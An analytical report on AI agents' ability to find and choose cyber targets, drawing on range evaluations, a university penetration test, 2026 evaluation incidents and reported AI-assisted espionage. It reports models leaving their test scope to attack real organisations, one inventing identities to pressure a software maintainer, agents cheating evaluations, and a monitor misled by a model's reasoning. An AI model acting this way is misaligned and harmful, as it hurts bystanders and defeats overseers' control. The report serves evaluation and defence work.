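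AISI describes its ranges as "sequential attack chains" that begin once the attacker has access to the network. This differs from the open-ended exploration that Ghanem wanted, because the designers planned a route and put a weakness at each stage. An agent can therefore assume, as in a CTF task, that there is a way through.

How hard each weakness is to find depends on how many other machines surround it and what the prompt reveals about them. AISI's post on Mythos Preview covers neither point, but it does state that evaluators explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. Under those conditions, the only disadvantage to an agent of scanning everything it can reach is the time it takes.

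An agent may also finish a run without finding every weakness on the route. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a fault in the test itself may skip some of the discovery the designers meant to measure.

### A network without a planned route

AISI's Zero Energy range has no planned route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a path that nobody had planted. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

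*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and has separate parts for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

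The agents started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no account in the company's domains. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research domain's built-in administrator account. Zorz writes that AISI gave them this objective "and nothing else".

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

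The successful agents did original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) concludes that the models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed in the range.

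Several of AISI's caveats concern how hard it was to break in. The evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was responding to alarms. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The software also lacked the latest security updates.

The designers had intended agents to take over machines on the edge of the network first and use them to get further in. However, a misconfigured router let an agent disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services and the domain controllers from its starting machine. The agent therefore no longer had to find a suitable entry point, capture it and look around from there.

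The agents still had to notice that the router allowed this. The designers had overlooked the fault, so the agents made a real discovery, though not the kind the range was built to test.

The objective of recovering a domain administrator's password also shows the agent, before it sends its first command, that domain controllers matter most. These servers check logins and store the domain's password data, and they are hard to hide because other machines need to find them whenever someone logs in. The agent still has to work out how to reach one, but knowing the destination makes it much easier to prioritise hosts.

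Finally, the network was small, with no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in most companies. Forgotten servers and abandoned test machines would have given the agents more dead ends to explore, but probably also easier ways in.

### Has discovery stopped being a barrier?

The table shows what the agents already had when they started and what remained for them to find.

| Range | Starting access | Objective | Route |
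|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | A Kali Linux machine | At least one key host or important data | Known flaws and stored passwords |
| The Last Ones | Access to the network | Full control of the network | 32 planned steps |
| Zero Energy | A Kali Linux machine with network access, plus the router fault | One administrator's password data | None planned |

These results may mean that discovery inside a network no longer limits the best agents. Zero Energy is the strongest evidence for this, because it had no planned path for the agents to follow.

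Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, a small difference for two models that were so far apart on Zero Energy. If the short challenges cover ordinary scanning and movement between machines, GPT-5.6 Sol could already do both. It probably failed on Zero Energy because it couldn't find new ways past the defences, not because it couldn't find the machines.

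On a more sceptical reading, the results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower may show only that agents can follow a planned path when told the goal. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in some runs, but in *AgentCyberRange*, where most machines are decoys, it often overlooked passwords that would have led it further.

Zero Energy rules out the part of the sceptical reading about a planned path, but not the part about a stated goal, because the objective pointed the agents towards particular machines on a small network. The best agents of late 2026 can very probably explore a small, unmonitored network and find a route to a named target. There is much less evidence about how they would do on a large network full of irrelevant machines, or without a named target.

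The number of irrelevant machines greatly affects how many tokens an attack uses. If only one machine is useful and the agent tries machines in random order, the simple model of search predicts an average of 14.5 dead ends on a network of 30 machines and 249.5 on a network of 500. If each dead end used a million tokens, those on the larger network would add about 250 million tokens to the attack, more than three times the 73.1 million that GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy.

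At the rates implied by the median run, 250 million tokens would cost about $570 and take about 53 hours. That would hardly deter an attacker with a valuable target, and a capable agent should do better than random. So even several hundred irrelevant machines might only slow these models down on an unwatched network.

Defenders could make the same search much riskier by monitoring the network, since an agent that attacks 250 wrong machines has 250 chances to set off an alarm. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 52% compared with 51%. Agents that explore well on an unmonitored network may therefore have to search far less and choose targets far better on a monitored one.

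AISI could learn more from the runs it already has by comparing the routes the agents took. If the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy took several different routes, the models are probably good at finding openings in general. If they all relied on the router fault and then attacked the same service, the runs are closer to one discovery repeated 23 times. On The Last Ones, evaluators could sort the failed runs by whether the agent had found the next machine before it got stuck. If a high share never found it, discovery was still a barrier for those models.

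Answering other questions would require new runs. AISI could repair the router, add irrelevant machines and keep everything else the same. It could also make the objective vaguer. OpenAI counts a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Getting the password of a named account is a fairly low-level goal. An agent told instead to steal the company's most valuable research would have to find out what the company was working on, judge which project was worth most and locate the files.

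## Tests that touched real networks

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers on the computer science network of a large research university, which had agreed to the test. They gave the agents no specific target, instructing them to find, exploit and record every vulnerability they could within a list of address ranges and to touch nothing outside it.

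The scope covered 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five that required the university's VPN. Lin and colleagues put its size at about 8,000 hosts, but they probably counted addresses rather than running machines, because the permitted ranges add up to just under 8,000 addresses. The number of live machines could be much lower.

No tester could examine all 8,000 addresses closely, since ten hours divided evenly among them would leave 4.5 seconds for each. Scanning software can rule out the empty addresses, but the tester still has to decide which of the remaining machines deserve attention, without knowing whether any given one has a flaw. The network belonged to a working department, and nobody had planted a route or added decoys, so the dead ends were ordinary machines.

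Valid findings also differed in value, because each earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 2 for a minor one. But in *AgentCyberRange*, every captured machine on a route counts the same. A large scope with no named target therefore tests prioritisation better than most ranges do, because an agent has many more ways to waste time and gains more by choosing well.

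### What people and agents found

Lin and colleagues built a harness called ARTEMIS for the study and ran two versions of it, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models. The table compares both versions with other agents and with the highest- and lowest-scoring testers. The agents' counts of valid reports are calculated from the published percentages.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
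|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tester | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring tester | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a harness called MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo had succeeded on 37 of 40 emulated networks, but here it stalled in early reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task plan.

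A single-target test would not have shown most of the difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent. With GPT-5, they scored 48.6% and 45.9% on Cybench, apparently a gap of one task. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent, probably partly because CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes. When the model in ARTEMIS tries to stop, the harness summarises its work and starts a new session, so ARTEMIS kept going for the full ten hours that counted.

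The testers made far fewer false reports than ARTEMIS. Of their 71 reports, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS together submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

### How they chose, and what they missed

People and agents both began by scanning the ranges to list machines and services, then probed whatever looked promising. They followed up on leads differently. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once in this study. ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate anything noteworthy that a scan found. The tester who came third overall noticed a vulnerable directory server, meant to look at it later and never went back.

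This doesn't show that ARTEMIS ranked its targets better. ARTEMIS could follow one lead without dropping another, so the order in which it pursued them mattered less. Extra sub-agents were also cheap, since the GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour in total and the mixed version $59.

ARTEMIS also tended to report a finding and move on, while the best testers more often used a finding to get further in. Eight of the ten testers discovered that a remote-control device gave anyone access to a Windows machine. ARTEMIS found the device too, but it reported minor faults in the software and missed the serious one, partly because it struggled with graphical interfaces. The testers found an old management server but gave up on it because modern browsers couldn't open its web page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they didn't need a browser.

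Finding many of the other flaws depended on where a tester happened to look. The ten testers found 49 different valid vulnerabilities in total, but no one found more than 13, and most of the 49 appeared in only one or two testers' reports. Nobody has a complete list of the network's flaws, so the study can't show how many went unfound.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. It found one of the four when the hint named only the machine, and three with the most detailed hint. Choosing the wrong machine was therefore not the main problem for these flaws, and Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS struggled more to recognise a flaw than to exploit it. But they tried each hint only once per flaw, and with the most detailed hint ARTEMIS missed the one flaw it had found from the machine's name alone, so chance played a part.

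### What one cooperative network cannot show

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that their defences would normally have blocked, so an agent could scan noisily without losing access. Ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS version are too few for firm statistical comparisons, and a different network might have favoured the other side. The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

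The study tested host prioritisation but not target selection, because the researchers and the university had already chosen which organisation to attack. It also gave points for every valid flaw, though a spy looking for one research archive would have to ignore most of them.

No agent left the permitted ranges. The prompt forbade it, and a member of the research team watched every session and could kill the agent, shut down its machine or cut its connection. The agents also had thousands of permitted addresses, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. In several tests in 2026, agents did have a reason to look elsewhere.

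### How agents reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened in capture-the-flag (CTF) tests built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

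OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed similar events in tests by Irregular. AISI reported a separate case in which its evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. The table shows how each agent reached the outside system.

| Agent | What happened to the intended task | How the agent came to the outside system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag | Mistook a company with a nearly identical name for part of the test |
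| Anthropic research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Searched nearby addresses and mistook real machines for other competitors' targets |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Found an outside machine and assumed it belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It looked for a way in through public software | Hit bystanders it had not aimed at |
| OpenAI model | Not described | Mistook a real website for the fictional target |
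| Google's Gemini | Not described | Mistook three real companies' sites for authorised targets |
| Meta model | Not described | Not disclosed |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | It could not find a way into the range, or thought there was none | Sought out real people and software projects |

No evaluator in these cases deliberately named the outside organisation as a target, but several of the cases are explained by an accidental match of names. Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers chose a fictional company name without realising that it matched a real, little-known domain. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time on the intended target, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real domain. OpenAI (2026) describes the same kind of confusion by one of its models.

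It is less clear how Gemini reached three real companies in Google's test. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, also reports a fictional company that shared a real one's name, but one shared name doesn't explain all three. In two cases, Gemini used login details that were already public, which may have led it to those companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google maintains that the model mistook all three sites for part of the test and stopped when it found they were not.

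Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software registry, intending it for the fictional company, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new software. The model had not known that these firms existed, but when one of their scanners exposed its own login details, the model chose to use them to enter that firm's database.

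Too little is public about Meta's case to classify it. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model exploited a flaw in a third-party service. Meta has not named the affected company or identified the systems, as eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes.

### Agents that sought out real people

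The clearest case of an agent looking for outside targets comes from AISI's *Incident Report*. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, with internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, so the other 17, all by Mythos 5, must have come from nine of its 43 runs.

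In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent picked these people because of what they controlled, which makes this case closer to target selection than any of the mistaken-identity cases. But it was choosing a means of finishing an assigned task, not deciding which organisation was worth attacking.

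The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed. On the open internet, a run can use what earlier runs discovered, so evaluators can no longer treat the runs as independent measurements of what an agent finds.

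### A named target is not a boundary

Irregular's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network, and in the vast majority of runs agents stayed inside that network. But Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

An agent that assumes a CTF task is solvable has some reason to look elsewhere when the named machine yields no flag. Three of Anthropic's four incidents followed trouble with the intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to abandon the task, but a harness fault prevented this, and the model tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target dead.

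Mistaking real systems for part of the test explains only part of this behaviour. In July Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs from its run to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. Google's account of what Gemini believed deserves similar caution.

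Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company's site, changing what it saw each time:

| Added information | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was long established | 67% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% |
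| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

For this model, permission mattered much more than whether the target was real. Evaluators who want agents to avoid outsiders should therefore state the scope of the test rather than rely on realistic details to deter them.

An agent may become less likely to follow even a clear instruction as a long run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the step. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems but gave no rules for using the internet. Anthropic suggested in July that a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, which looks a little optimistic given this evidence.

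### Open choices and closed networks

A test is more informative when the agent chooses its own targets, but it is also harder to contain. If the agent may attack only one address, the evaluator can easily detect and block any attempt to reach another. If the agent has to find its own targets, it must be allowed to explore, and the evaluator has to distinguish a bold but legitimate search from the start of a real attack. This is one reason evaluators fix the scope; another is that they want to isolate one skill.

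The university study shows that a test can let an agent choose between machines within a firm boundary. Its supervision would be hard to scale up, because a researcher can watch a handful of sessions but not 141,006. Choosing between organisations is even harder to test on real systems, because every organisation would have to consent. Evaluators could instead invent several companies and put them all on a sealed network, provided that none shares its name with a real one.

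Since the incidents, evaluators have announced stricter controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators check the isolation before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the test environment under close human supervision, so that evaluators can find the gaps.
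- Evaluators confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor that knows the scope watches each run, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent leaves it.

AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require evaluators to justify internet access. It will also check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers. Irregular has fixed the known faults and is preparing guidance on containment.

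Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it was also misled by the model's argument that everything was simulated. Newer models still need containment, because in simulated versions of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

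Making every challenge solvable removes one reason for agents to go out of scope, but it also restores the assumption that the target is vulnerable. Anthropic now separately tests how models handle simulated CTF tasks whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. An evaluator could also mix secure and vulnerable machines on a sealed network and give the agent a working way to report that it found nothing.

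## Reports of AI-run espionage and who chose the victims

Attackers, unlike evaluators, don't need an organisation's consent, so their operations are the likeliest place to find an agent choosing its own victims.

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

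### Who decided what in each phase

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What humans decided |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks, catalogued services, picked out high-value systems | Whether to go on to exploitation |
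| Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote attacks and tested them | Whether to break in |
| Stealing passwords and spreading | Collected passwords, tested where they worked, moved between systems | Whether to use the passwords, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |
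| Documentation | Recorded the whole attack | Whether to hand access to other teams |

An operator began by typing in a target. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team studying dangerous capabilities, told Congress that the target could be "an entity, or an entity's network" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The group's harness then set Claude to investigate several targets at once. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences.

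In a shorter post under the same title as the full report, Anthropic states that the human operators chose the targets. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat-intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the victims closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want, which fits human selection. But Anthropic can see only what people type into Claude, so it could not tell if the operators had drawn up their list with a scanner or another company's model.

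Once the operators had named an organisation, Claude did much of the work of prioritising its hosts. In one successful break-in, it found internal services, mapped the network across several address ranges, and identified databases and workflow platforms as high-value systems. It also worked out which stolen passwords gave access to which systems. Anthropic describes Claude's movement through the targeted networks as "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure".

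This is evidence of prioritisation on real networks, whereas the agents in *AgentCyberRange* wasted many steps on decoys. But Anthropic does not say how many systems Claude attacked without success, so nobody can compare its choices with a random order. Recognising a database server as valuable also takes little judgement, since most intruders would want to look there.

Sorting data by intelligence value is harder, because the value depends on what the group wants. The group had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and Claude carried them out without seeing the wider purpose. An agent that thinks it is testing a company's defences can tell that a file is confidential, but not whether a foreign government wants it. Either the group told Claude in its prompts what to look for, or Claude relied on a general idea of what is sensitive. Anthropic hasn't published the prompts,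 so it is unclear which.

### How much the harness decided

The harness tracked the progress of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from separate sessions. It also adapted its later requests to what Claude had found. The people who wrote this software may therefore have set some of the order of work, much as the harness in *CTFExplorer* assigned a team of agents to every open port. Klein told CyberScoop that humans built the harness and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

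In later research at Anthropic, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, fewer than several low-risk actors did. They too emphasised the harness, saying the group stood out because this software let Claude chain those techniques together.

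Guru and colleagues also point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an agent's decision to change direction during an attack. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists Claude's scanning, network mapping and discovery of high-value systems. It doesn't list the selection of the 30 organisations, and ATT&CK has no tactic for choosing victims. The entry relies on Anthropic's report, so it doesn't independently confirm who did what.

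### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but has described that work in several ways. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work. In the shorter post, it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham told Congress at one point that it was a share of the tasks, and at another that it was a share of the work that previously required humans. Anthropic has not published a list of tasks or explained how it counted them.

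The full report does give times for two examples.

| Example | Claude's work | Human review | Claude's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |

The last column is calculated from the published times. The lower figure combines the longest review with the shortest job, and the higher figure combines the shortest review with the longest job. If longer jobs had longer reviews, Claude's share would be about 95–97%, which is above Anthropic's overall estimate, possibly because humans also spent time setting up each attack.

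The estimate probably leaves out the work of building the harness. Graham described the human share as reviewing Claude's outputs and directing the models, which doesn't cover writing the software beforehand. Counting that work would raise the human share, though the increase would shrink with each new target.

However Anthropic counted, the figure measures activity rather than the importance of decisions. Typing in 30 names might take a few minutes, a tiny share of a campaign in which Claude made thousands of requests. But that list determined the victims, and a slower agent would still have attacked the same ones. Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. A few decisions can determine who gets attacked and what the attackers take, even if an agent does nearly everything in between.

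Human approval sometimes came late. In the database example, Claude had extracted password data, created a permanent backdoor account and downloaded the results to a local machine before an operator approved the final choice of data to take. The operator could still limit what the group kept, but Claude had already made several consequential choices.

### Checking Claude's findings

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

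A false password is much easier to catch than a bad ranking, because it fails when someone tries it. If Claude marks one database as valuable and another as worthless, the operator can inspect the first but has little reason to open the second. Anthropic mostly describes errors that operators would notice, so Claude may also have misjudged what mattered in ways that nobody saw.

It is also unclear how carefully the operators checked Claude's work. Graham testified that false results forced them to spend more time on validation, but 2 to 20 minutes isn't long to review several hours of work. The examples may leave out some of the checking, or the operators may have approved most results after a quick look. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work.

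The most useful missing number is how often operators overruled Claude's choice of system or data. Claude was in effect setting the priorities if they rarely did so, but was closer to an assistant preparing a first draft if they did so often.

### Victims found by scanning

Some attackers start without a list of targets. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

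Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to an organisation's network from outside. It looked for vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology. Anthropic calls this "opportunistic targeting". The variety of victims fits that description, since a hospital and a church have little in common as targets except that both may have a vulnerable gateway.

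Scanning produced candidate targets, and the criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that included rules for prioritising them. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary, where the first request was to connect to several gateways and identify the organisations behind them. If real sessions went like this, the attacker sometimes learned who the victims were only after finding a way in. The summary lists a government financial institution as the main focus and several companies as abandoned targets, but it doesn't show whether Claude or the criminal dropped the companies.

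Anthropic's descriptions of the case don't quite agree. In August it wrote that AI was making "both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization". The specific decisions it credited to Claude were how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the ransom demands, not which organisations to attack. In November it described humans as still directing these operations. Most likely, scanning supplied the candidates and the criminal's rules did much to determine which ones mattered.

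The same report also describes a Chinese group that evidently chose a country first and then used scanning to find machines there. The group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese critical infrastructure and used Claude to develop tools for scanning Vietnamese addresses. It appears to have compromised telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems.

In another case, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to analyse data stolen from people's computers, including which websites they visited and how often. The resulting profiles could help criminals decide whom to attack next. This is a form of target selection, but only among people whose computers were already infected.

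### Who picked the targets in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Agents had become more autonomous, but humans were "still heavily involved in target selection".

| Group | Victims or intended victims | How the group arrived at them |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, many in Ukrainian or European government and defence | A human made each targeting decision |
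| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | About 50 organisations | Scans began with chosen sectors and then expanded |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Mostly by following stolen or leaked credentials |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | The operator wanted access to an unreleased Claude model |
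| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think-tanks | The operator had a political aim |

An agent's degree of autonomy doesn't determine who picks its victims. Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 among its most autonomous cases, with agents attacking several victims in parallel for hours or days. In the last two, the choice of victims followed from what the operators wanted. GTG-50020 attacked the 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one method with small changes. The operator kept a separate scope file for each target, and the agents moved on to the next domain when they finished one.

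GTG-10007 came closest to delegating the choice of victims. Its reconnaissance software started with particular sectors, looked up their systems in a search engine for internet-connected machines, identified what they ran and matched them against known flaws. Each round's findings expanded the set of targets for the next, so a system that no human had named could become a target.

This is still weaker than an agent deciding whom to attack. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the additions were new organisations or more machines belonging to the same ones, and a program can expand a list without judging which entries are worth the effort. The operators also still decided where to put their own time, reserving hands-on work for victims in China while their automated workflows targeted organisations around the world.

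In GTG-50014, much of the selection seems to have happened without anyone judging the victim. One operator's software downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. This software and a second pipeline, which collected stolen keys to code repositories, supplied the initial access for most of the breaches linked to that operator. A company became a candidate because it had leaked a working key, regardless of its business or assets.

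Cheaper attacks may make this approach more common. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of attacking while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so marginal targets become worthwhile. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of earning $50,000, or $500 on average. A criminal would skip that target if the attack cost $1,000, but it would be worth trying at $100. An attacker with costs that low has less need to choose targets carefully. A spy who wants one company's drone designs gains much less from cheaper attacks, because breaking into 100 other companies won't produce those designs.

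### Reports from other companies

Google has reported a more autonomous attack than any of these. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system called "exploit_agent" that ran intrusions without human involvement at any stage. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack.

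With this design, the update determines which product to attack, and any user of that product who hasn't installed the update is a possible victim. Yet the stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto's account of Google's findings doesn't explain this narrower selection. A person may have set the system to search for French sites before it started, which would be consistent with no human taking part in the intrusion itself. People did at least set the system up, since a comment in the configuration file marked where the user should enter access keys.

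Google had described a similar division of work in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed technical problems and switched network addresses without an operator, but the scanning followed prepared playbooks.

The clearest sign of an agent changing its own priorities comes from Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to IT Brew, an attacker used an agent called Hermes, which looked up published flaws after its first attacks failed and moved on to ones it judged to be "higher-value". Hermes chose among flaws, so this doesn't show that it picked the organisations.

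The change of plan also seems to have achieved little. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, less than 1%. There may have been others it couldn't see.

### Criticism of the November report

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that could help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

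The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without the missing indicators, other organisations can't tell whether they were victims too. Their absence also limits what anyone can conclude about target selection. Thirty organisations that match a spy agency's interests look like a chosen list, but they might be part of a much broader search if the group also attacked hundreds of others without using Claude.

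Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders didn't know how often humans had to intervene or which tasks AI had really accelerated. Without those details, they can't check the 80 to 90% estimate.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes suspicions that the company had played down the human role and was using its report as marketing. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

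Anthropic has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable, which is a good reason to be cautious about the 80 to 90% figure but a weaker reason to doubt that humans picked the victims. A company trying to exaggerate its model's autonomy would have gained more by claiming that the model had chosen them. Anthropic also disclosed two unflattering facts about Claude, that it fell for a cover story and that it invented results.

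In response to the complaint about indicators, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements. He didn't dispute that people had played a large part. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people, but it still needed a human operator, which is why Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic.

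The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect who chose the victims, but Anthropic had used the request rate as part of its evidence for how little humans were involved.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would choose an American model, whose maker was likely to notice, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. If she is right, the attackers might have picked some victims for the attention they would attract, but Saade offered no direct evidence of this.

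The cases Anthropic publishes are also unusual. The company describes those in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues found that in the broader set of 832 banned accounts, only 54 actors (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a network. Most of the others would have had few chances to let an agent choose its next host.

### Inability or preference

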